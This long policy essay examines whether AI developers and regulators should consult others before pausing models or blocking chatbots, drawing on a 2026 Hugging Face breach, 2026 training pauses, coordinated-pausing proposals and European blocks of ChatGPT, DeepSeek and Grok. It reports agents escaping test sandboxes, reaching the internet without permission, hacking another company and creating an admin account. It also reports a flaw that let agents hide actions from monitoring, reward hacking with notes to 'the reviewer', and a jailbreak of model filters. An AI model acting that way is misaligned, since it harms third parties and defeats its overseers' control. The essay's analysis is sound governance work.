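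The remaining objection is that when everyone shares responsibility, nobody may act. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that any of several governments can stop a system, that the one that acts loses 1 point, and that each loses 10 points if none acts. A government on its own would certainly act. With five who can't coordinate, each hopes that another will take the blame. In the equilibrium where all five follow the same strategy, each holds back about 56% of the time, and the chance that none of them acts is about 6%. With two governments, that chance is 1%.

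The reply is that these governments fail because they can't talk to each other, and that consulting would let them agree which one will act. But the danger returns if the consultation ends without anyone knowing who decides, and this can happen inside a single organisation. In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that the board existed. OpenAI now plans to define who can decide to pause or end such activity. A duty to consult would also need to specify who decides, and the simplest way is to leave the decision with the party that raised the alarm.

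### Where the time went in July 2026

The Hugging Face incident began in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking abilities. It is a useful test case because both companies published accounts of it that include dates.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
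| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI's responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the hacking evaluations. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents first extract information from Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 13, 14:14 | Hugging Face's records of the agents' actions end. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
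| July 19, 12:03 | A new alert sounds at OpenAI. |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the runs. |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly. |

The sources give different starting dates because they count different events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a summary in which Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on July 9. The early actions in that reconstruction took place on an outside machine that the agents used as a base. METR and OpenAI both date the attack on Hugging Face itself from July 11.

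The evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew is weaker than the evidence about what the agents did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They studied the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, and they did not check the claims in its report. The dates of the internal alerts therefore come from OpenAI alone, though most of them are embarrassing for the company, which makes them easier to believe.

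Hugging Face lost most of its time between collecting the evidence and recognising how serious it was. The agents were inside its production systems for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. Recorded Future relays Hugging Face's account that its software had already connected the warning signs, but the result was not judged critical enough to wake the response team in time. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the cut-off to Monday, July 13. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

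Consultation did not delay the response, because Hugging Face could close its own systems without anyone's agreement. It did need other companies' help with the analysis afterwards, but the safety filters on commercial AI models blocked requests that contained real attack data, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the commercial models as Anthropic's. If Hugging Face had needed that analysis before it could act, the filters would have delayed its response.

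**OpenAI** lost much more time, and again consulting was not the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Responders saw it, correctly linked it to the evaluation and let the run continue, which was a failure of judgement more than of detection. A second opinion would have been easiest to get at this point, since the team that had noticed the message board in May worked for the same company, and even a two-day discussion would have left plenty of time.

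After that, the problem was detection. From July 8 to July 13, the agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, according to METR. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came about 199 hours after the agents had entered Hugging Face and six days after they had left. At h = 0.01, a danger that runs unnoticed for 199 hours has an 86% chance of becoming irreversible. Another 24 hours of consultation would add only three percentage points, because the danger would probably already be irreversible. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight.

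On July 19 there was no time for a long consultation. OpenAI's responders needed five and a half hours to get from the alert to the first stops, and in that time the agents took full control of a server in the company's network and created an administrator account. A rule requiring OpenAI to wait 24 hours for outside views would have been absurd that day. Three weeks earlier, with the same type of evaluation, the same rule would have been harmless and might have prevented the whole incident, so no fixed period would have suited both dates.

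Contact between the companies saved time only in finding out who was responsible. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this under July 16.) Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies worked out that same day that the agents were OpenAI's.

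They might have made it sooner if Hugging Face had been able to send its technical evidence to the main AI developers on July 13, though it is unclear when its investigators found the server name. Dubach recommends giving whoever runs such a test a proven way to contact affected third parties. This would have cost OpenAI almost nothing and would not have delayed any shutdown.

The incident suggests that stopping an attack and responding to the attacker need different rules. Hugging Face could safely lock out an unknown intruder on July 13. Schneier thought that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the incident would have been an international crisis. A government that retaliated on July 17 would have been guessing whom to blame, and three more days of exchanging information would have given it the right answer. The incident doesn't show how long a formal consultation would take,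 because nobody held one before acting.

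## Should a developer consult others before pausing its own model?

A developer that thinks its own model may be dangerous should normally be free to pause it without asking anyone. It bears most of the losses from a pause, knows the system better than outsiders do, and can usually restart training from a saved copy. A duty to ask first would mainly add to the many reasons developers already have for not pausing.

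Even a small cost of consulting others can deter a company from a worthwhile pause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pause costs a developer 1.5 and removes a 10% chance of a disaster that would do 100 in harm. The expected benefit to the world is 10. If a fifth of the harm would fall on the developer, its own expected benefit is 2, slightly more than the pause costs. Now add a duty to consult that costs the company 0.6 in delay, lawyers and leaks. Pausing now costs the company 2.1, which is more than its benefit, so it doesn't pause and the world loses a net benefit of 8.5.

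The unilateralist's curse is also weaker when a developer pauses only its own model. If the most alarmed of five developers does this, the other four developers' models keep running.

Many pauses are too quick or too small for outsiders to be useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a filter that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a human. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, after the model began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign of reward hacking, or earning rewards in training without properly doing the task. It went back to a saved copy and changed the training tasks. It's hard to see what a rival or a government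 would have added to that decision.

### Why a developer should still contact others early

Rivals' models may have the same fault. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had seen models escape test environments, as OpenAI had. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its hacking tests. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

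The best evidence that contact helps is from July, when OpenAI's announcement that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Within nine days Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which it reported on July 30. The announcement helped even though the causes differed. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw, while an outside evaluator had mistakenly left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. Anthropic needed only the facts to find its incidents, not a say in what OpenAI did with its own models.

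A developer also has reason to contact customers, but only when it is withdrawing a model they already use. A hospital that has built a model into its record-keeping needs to know that the model is being withdrawn and what will replace it. The developer can agree on a substitute with its most dependent customers long before any emergency, so that it only has to notify them when one happens. Fable 5's filters already do something similar when they pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

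The hardest problem is that a developer that pauses alone may only hand the lead to its rivals. Suppose five developers have models with the same fault, and each has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident this month. The chance of at least one incident is 41%. If one developer pauses alone, it falls to 34%. But if the other four rush to take advantage and the risk from each rises to 12%, the chance is back up to 40%. If the risk from each rises above about 12.3%, an incident is more likely than if nobody had paused. If the developer also explains the fault to its rivals when it pauses, and this halves the risk from each, the chance of an incident falls to about 19%.

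A developer that pauses therefore has a good reason to tell its rivals why, and to hope that they pause too. Hoping is unreliable, so researchers have tried to replace it with a procedure.

### Coordinated pausing

The best-known early proposal is *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises its five steps:

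1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A model "fails" if it turns out to have one.
2. The developer of a model that fails pauses further training of it. It also stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure, and they too stop work on similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
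5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The developer that finds the problem never has to ask permission to pause its model. It pauses first and then has a duty to notify its rivals, who have a duty to act.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the rivals stop.

- With voluntary pausing, nobody has promised anything, and developers pause because of public pressure.
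- Under a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to notify each other of failures and to pause.
- With a mutual auditor, each developer separately hires the same outside tester and promises to pause when that tester reports a failure, whether in its own model or in someone else's.
- Under pausing requirements, the law obliges them to stop.

The scheme's main weakness is that it spreads false alarms. With five safe models and a 10% false-alarm rate for each test, at least one model fails 41% of the time. Most of those cases would stop only one company without coordination, but could stop all five with it. A company that has fallen behind might welcome a doubtful result that halts the leader. To limit these problems, rivals could first check whether their own models share the fault, and pause everything similar only if the danger is severe or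 they can't tell. That would restore some consultation at the point where a pause would affect many companies.

The conditions for restarting are also difficult to specify. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) covers treaties between states, but much of its analysis also applies to a developer pausing its own model. A condition for lifting a limit should track whether the danger has gone and be easy to verify, but these aims tend to conflict. A fixed end date, for example, is very easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the time preparing to speed up afterwards.

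No group of leading developers appears to have adopted coordinated pausing, which Finke still listed as a proposal in 2026. Companies have taken more modest steps. Felstead describes an information-sharing arrangement, announced in March 2025, among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has published few details of how the arrangement works. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already available to the public, by which point it was too late to pause their training.

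Congress is considering a narrower step. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A coordinated pause requires this ability, but a company could comply with the bill without coordinating with anyone.

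### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | When it described the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the Hugging Face incident, with runs restored case by case | August 18 |
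| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | August 18, while still on hold |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Running again by August 31 | August 31 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 | August 31 |
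| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending October 1 | By September 25, with an account of the restart on October 23 |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and from Anthropic's post. None of them mentions consulting a rival, a government or a customer before the company stopped work. As far as the public record shows, both companies acted alone and explained themselves later. They may have had private conversations, and Anthropic's outside testers must have learned that their tests were off.

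OpenAI's decision to stop without consulting others first seems to have been fine. It had just discovered that its agents had attacked another company, and spending two weeks asking for opinions would have been ridiculous. The burden also fell mainly on OpenAI, which reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." The pauses were narrow, too. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that the August pause covered less than the word implies, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while its largest run was on hold.

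When Anthropic paused outside hacking tests, it lost some independent scrutiny of its unreleased models, because these tests exist to find dangers that the developer has overlooked. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt new rules, such as cutting off internet access by default and checking this before each test. Testers are worth consulting before a long pause because they may know a safer way to continue.

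Saying nothing about the pauses for weeks also caused confusion. In mid-August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) therefore presented OpenAI as having slowed down while Anthropic had not. But Anthropic's own pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so it had probably already begun. People at OpenAI may have worried about losing ground to a competitor that had also partly stopped. A two-line notice from each company would have corrected this.

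OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting on October 1. The company did not describe the restart until October 23, too late for anyone with doubts to object before training resumed.

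Consultation would have been most useful before the restart. The danger from a system mostly stops growing once it is off, so the developer has time to wait for advice. Outsiders also had relevant knowledge, because METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The same reviewers seem an obvious choice to check them before a restart.

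A company that needs permission to restart its model may decide never to pause it. Reviewers should therefore have a deadline for raising objections but no power to veto the restart. If OpenAI had sent METR its evidence on September 28, for example, and asked for objections within three days, it could still have restarted on October 1.

Shelving a model before release is easier still. In late September, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The delay was open-ended, but no customers depended on the model yet, so OpenAI had little reason to consult anyone about holding it back. Its rivals would still benefit from knowing what the tests had found.

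A developer can also fail people by telling them too little about an incident, whether or not it pauses its models. OpenAI was late in notifying Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A duty to consult before pausing would not have helped, because Australia needed to know what had happened to its own system rather than to be consulted about OpenAI's training. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each of them needed a prompt warning, which should not have to wait for a discussion about whether to pause.

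### Who switched off Claude Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 to comply with the directive of June 12, not by its own choice, and it could comply only by switching the model off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

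*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that a government intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model for the first time. Because the suspension followed a government order, it isn't evidence that developers will pause voluntarily, or that they do so without consulting others. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. When it later tested other models, all of them could produce the same exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

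The case is more useful as a lesson about what a developer and a government can settle in advance. Anthropic noted that companies had no common way to rate a jailbreak, meaning a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools,
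- how many different harmful tasks it works for,
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and
- how easily someone could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the scale's first criterion. If officials had already accepted the scale, a phone call about that criterion might have been enough.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. For the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids, it will start putting preliminary defences in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This means it won't wait for the government's opinion, which is right when a company is restricting its own model.

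### When a pause depends on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for such a condition is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will reach the most dangerous capabilities first, and the careful company will have less money and influence to do anything about it. But a company with a big lead can stop for a while and still be ahead.

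This is a reasonable argument for one company, but it works badly as a rule for everyone. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the condition, none would pause. Yet a pause is most valuable in a close race, because that is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Each company also judges for itself how large its lead is and how careless its rivals are, and has an obvious interest in the answer.

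Anthropic paused some of its training that summer despite the condition. Suspending the riskiest training environments for a few weeks sets a company back much less than halting development, so a company can do it even when rivals are close behind. Anthropic now distinguishes between pacing within a company, which the company can do alone, and pacing across the field, which requires coordination between government and industry.

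*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours.

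Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer's pauses. The companies' own accounts point more to the incidents, and OpenAI also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. His criticism is fair, because a rival can't rely on a pause that it learns about afterwards and that the company can end whenever it likes.

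Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators and coordinated checkpoints. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators are easy to offer because a company can host them whatever its rivals do. They could also make the rest of the plan more credible, since a competitor is more likely to believe that Anthropic has stopped a training run if independent evaluators are on site. But coordinating the pace requires rivals to talk to each other about slowing down, which can be illegal.

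### Does competition law forbid the conversation?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they usually condemn some kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without considering the justification. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that neither would train a new model for two months, that could count as restricting output.

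Felstead applies this to the four versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because the law covers only agreements and a company that stops by itself hasn't made one. A pausing agreement carries a considerable risk of automatic condemnation. A court may see the use of a mutual auditor as much the same, since one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. However, an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason. A pause required by law is safe.

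In its charter, OpenAI promises that if another careful project comes close to building AI with human-level general ability first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead thinks stopping could count as OpenAI's own decision, but assisting would presumably need the other company's consent, and the arrangement could then become an agreement to restrict output.

What rivals discuss also matters. Felstead expects that sharing incident reports and testing each other's models would be unlikely to raise serious concerns, whereas exchanging prices or planned release dates could help companies collude. A developer that has found a fault can therefore probably describe it to its rivals, say that it has paused, and leave them to decide what to do. It gets into trouble if it offers to keep its model off until a set date on condition that they do the same, even though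 such an agreement would solve the problem of pausing alone.

Regulators and courts have good reason to be suspicious, because two companies that want to save money on training or keep prices high could call their agreement a safety pause. But legal uncertainty also discourages conversations that are probably legal. Felstead thinks courts might uphold most safety collaboration, but a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of an investigation, and customers or competitors can sue even if the government doesn't. Companies also have less official guidance since the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

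Congress could fix much of this. A 1993 law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already guarantees that many joint research projects are judged under the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific safety problem and that companies agree on through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. The exemption would cover "information or assistance" given to prevent, investigate or mitigate such a risk, so it would clearly help with warnings but might not help with an agreement to stop.

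Without waiting for Congress, companies can ask the Justice Department how it may respond to a proposed joint venture or other conduct. Its answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, and Felstead's analysis covers only US law, so developers would also need advice on the law in other countries. If OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals want to be able to pause together, they should write the agreement and submit it for review before an emergency, because they can't get a considered legal opinion during one.

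## Should one country's regulator wait for the others before blocking an AI service?

A national regulator shouldn't normally have to wait for other countries to agree before it blocks an AI service. But it should tell them straight away, and it should hear from the company before acting, unless harm is mounting by the hour. So far regulators have blocked chatbots over privacy and sexualised images, not over the catastrophic dangers that people fear most from frontier AI. But they faced the same practical problem, which is that a chatbot works in many countries at once while a regulator has powers only in its own.

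### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of this from the press. On March 30, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off its Italian users.

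The Garante's complaints went beyond the bug. In its later decision to fine the company, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante said it had suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and hadn't properly told people about it. ChatGPT also gave out false information about people and had no filter to keep out children under 13.

Italy based the order on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That article lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. When a company has a base in the EU, the authority in that country usually leads on cross-border cases and the others work through it, an arrangement called the one-stop shop. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU until February 15, 2024, so in March 2023 it had no lead authority and Italy could act on its own territory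 without asking anyone.

Il Foglio (2023) explained that the Garante's president had used an emergency procedure to issue the order himself, without waiting even for his own colleagues. The order would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30 | The president issues the order. |
| April 3 | OpenAI emails the Garante to offer a meeting. |
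| April 5 | The board and OpenAI's top managers meet by video. |
| April 8 | The board ratifies the order. |
| April 11 | The Garante sets nine conditions. It will suspend the order once OpenAI meets seven of them, for which the deadline is April 30. |
| April 13 | Europe's data protection authorities discuss the case and create a task force. |
| April 28 | OpenAI reports that it has met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT returns to Italy. |

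Most of these dates come from the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), in which the earliest contact with OpenAI is the email of April 3. The other European authorities seem to have first discussed the matter together on April 13, at a meeting of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings them together. The minutes, *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), list it under "any other business" as an Italian update on action already taken. Officials may have talked privately before then, but no published document suggests that the Garante consulted anyone outside its office before it acted.

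Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer, complained on a mailing list run by Nexa (2023), an internet research centre in Turin, that the order gave no reasons for its extraordinary urgency. That seems right to me. Apart from the bug, the faults had been there since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier, so the danger was growing slowly. Spending a week questioning OpenAI would have done little harm, and the company was willing to talk within days.

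On the other hand, the order worked. OpenAI published an explanation of how it trains its models, gave people a way to keep their chats out of training, and began asking users' ages. The Garante had required several of the new tools only for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered its form for objecting and requesting deletion to users across Europe, so people benefited in countries whose regulators had done nothing. Some of the changes were limited, though. The age check relied on what users declared, and OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements about people.

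The two sides also disagreed over an information campaign, one of the remaining conditions. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview and bought advertising space in two papers. The Garante objected strongly because it was supposed to agree the content beforehand. It had a legal right to complain, but the complaint was awkward because the Garante had blocked the service without a phone call.

The European task force was much slower. Its report came out in May 2024, thirteen months after it began work (EDPB, 2024). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the report gave only preliminary views and that investigations were still going on. Thirteen months exaggerates how long a consultation on the Italian block would have taken, because nobody had asked the task force to decide on a block. But a regulator that waited for a common European position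 on ChatGPT would have waited more than a year.

### How Italy lost the fine

The Garante continued its investigation after the service returned. In January 2024 it formally accused OpenAI of several breaches, and in November it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal.

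On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the Garante's whole decision. It found that the case had belonged to the Irish authority since February 2024, when that authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base. It didn't examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante had sent Ireland the breaches it thought were continuing and kept those it thought were over. The judge saw no legal basis for this split. He or she relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if no one has yet made a final decision.

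*OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), by OpenAI's law firm Wilson Sonsini, celebrates the result. But the judge did not find that the block had been a false alarm. OpenAI had challenged the fine and the campaign, not the March 2023 order, and the judge mentioned national authorities' emergency powers only as an exception that didn't apply. Just after the ruling, the Garante had not yet seen the reasoning and couldn't say whether it would appeal.

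Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. Italy has lost the case, and they doubt that Ireland can take over a case about conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. They worry that other companies could deliberately do the same by opening an EU office a month before a fine is due. The court's rule also has benefits, since it makes one regulator clearly responsible for each case and judges don't have to decide whether a breach has ended to work out who may rule on it. But it lets a company under investigation gain by prolonging the process.

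For emergencies, the ruling mostly shows what can go wrong after a block. The Garante acted within ten days of the bug but took another eighteen months after ChatGPT's return to impose the fine, and by then the company had moved out of its jurisdiction. If it had consulted the other authorities early, they could at least have agreed who would finish the case.

### DeepSeek gets two days

The Garante took a different approach in January 2025, when the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek very quickly became popular. On January 28 it asked the companies behind the service what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer, according to *AI* (2025), its public notice of the request.

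DeepSeek's operators replied in two days. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said they hadn't entered the Italian market, didn't plan to, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and weren't subject to the GDPR. The Garante found the reply wholly insufficient and ordered them the same day to stop processing Italians' data. The app was gone from the stores, but the website still worked in Italy.

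This consultation with the target was brief and had almost no downside, and it usefully showed the Garante that these companies weren't going to negotiate. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* describes the resulting limit as definitive, whereas the ChatGPT order was provisional. The ban was still in force in March 2026, more than a year later.

OpenAI cooperated with the Garante despite getting no warning, while DeepSeek refused even though the Garante had asked it first. A simple explanation is that OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back and DeepSeek said it wasn't looking for any. So the two cases don't show that consulting the target makes no difference or backfires.

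Other authorities again met after Italy had acted. On February 11, twelve days after the DeepSeek order, the EDPB widened the ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement generally. According to the EDPB (2025) minutes, the board made the task force the forum for coordination on DeepSeek and created a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters. An EDPB spokesperson quoted in The Star's *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025) said that several authorities had already started action by then.

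As a result, regulators have talked more than they have acted together. Christakis and Monga count a dozen European authorities investigating DeepSeek in parallel, with no lead authority because the company has no EU base. An Italian regulator has banned the service, but people in most neighbouring countries can still use it. The ban also doesn't stop an Italian company from running DeepSeek's models on its own computers, because DeepSeek publishes them.

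### Grok and the sexualised images

In December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it would digitally undress real people in photographs they uploaded. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Grok produced thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of minors.

India and France were among the first to respond, at the start of January 2026. India demanded a report on compliance, and French prosecutors widened an existing inquiry. On January 8 the European Commission ordered X, the social network where Grok runs, to keep its internal documents. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on January 10, and Malaysia followed a day later. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12. California's attorney general and Brazil's prosecutors made demands later in the month.

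Indonesia and Malaysia may well have influenced each other, but no international body coordinated the responses, before or after. Just Security calls it a textbook case of fragmented response. xAI responded by stopping Grok from making such images in places where they are illegal. The company saw this as complying with each country's law, but it wasn't much of a remedy for someone whose picture a stranger could still alter from another country.

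Just Security blames the lack of channels between governments, and proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. That would help regulators who hear about a problem late, but I doubt it would have changed much here, because the images were public and every regulator knew about them. Governments differed in their laws and in how much they were willing to do, and a warning from Indonesia's regulator doesn't make an image illegal in another country.

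Waiting would also have been a mistake, because nobody doubted that the danger was real. Even at 2,000 images an hour, the low end of "thousands," a two-day consultation would have allowed another 96,000 worldwide, and nobody can recall an image once people have copied it. But a wrongful block would have deprived people of a chatbot for a few days. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards.

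### Did acting first bring the others in?

In Europe, Italy's decision to act first did at least lead other regulators to meet. They set up the ChatGPT task force two weeks after Italy's order, and the minutes show that the order was the reason for the discussion. The link is weaker with DeepSeek, because other authorities were already acting, but *AI companies see EU data protection authorities set up AI enforcement task* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the wider task force followed the Italian block. The authorities probably would not have created either task force so quickly if Italy had asked for their views and waited.

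But none of the blocks led to a joint decision. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, by March 2026 the Garante was the only European authority that had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, and a court had just annulled that decision. After the Grok blocks, there wasn't even a task force.

Acting first also split the market, to very different degrees. Italians lost ChatGPT for four weeks and then got back much the same product as everyone else in Europe. The split over DeepSeek has lasted, and Grok's company made its split permanent policy. The outcome seems to depend on whether the company finds it easier to change the product for everyone or to switch something off in one country. Privacy notices are easy to offer everywhere, but a geographic filter is easy too, and a company that doesn't want to change its product will choose the filter.

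Ireland has shown how a regulator can avoid the split. In June 2024, after long discussions with the Irish authority, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. The authority used the pause to ask the EDPB for a formal opinion, and Meta added clearer notices and a better way to object before it began training in May 2025. In August 2024 the same authority went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently. Both results covered the whole EU because Ireland was the lead authority for both companies. The consultation on Meta took months but did no harm, because the training was already on hold.

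Those successes depended on the lead authority wanting to act. If it doesn't, requiring every other regulator to wait for it gives one country a veto, and the company chooses that country when it decides where to put its office.

These conclusions rest on a handful of cases that made the news. If a regulator privately consulted its counterparts abroad, learned that its concern was mistaken and dropped the idea, nobody would have reported it. There is also no recorded case of several countries consulting first and then blocking a chatbot together, so the Italian approach can't be compared with a coordinated one. The Garante imposed two of the blocks described here, so it is hard to separate the effect of acting first from the habits of one unusually active authority. OpenAI was also facing complaints and investigations elsewhere in Europe in the spring of 2023, and may have changed its product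 partly because of them.

The cases provide even less evidence about blocking a service that hospitals or banks depend on. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it, and few Italian businesses are likely to have built anything essential on it.

### What EU law asks of a regulator now

EU law mostly lets a national authority act first, and then limits how long it can go on alone.

| Rule | Who acts | Before the measure | After the measure |
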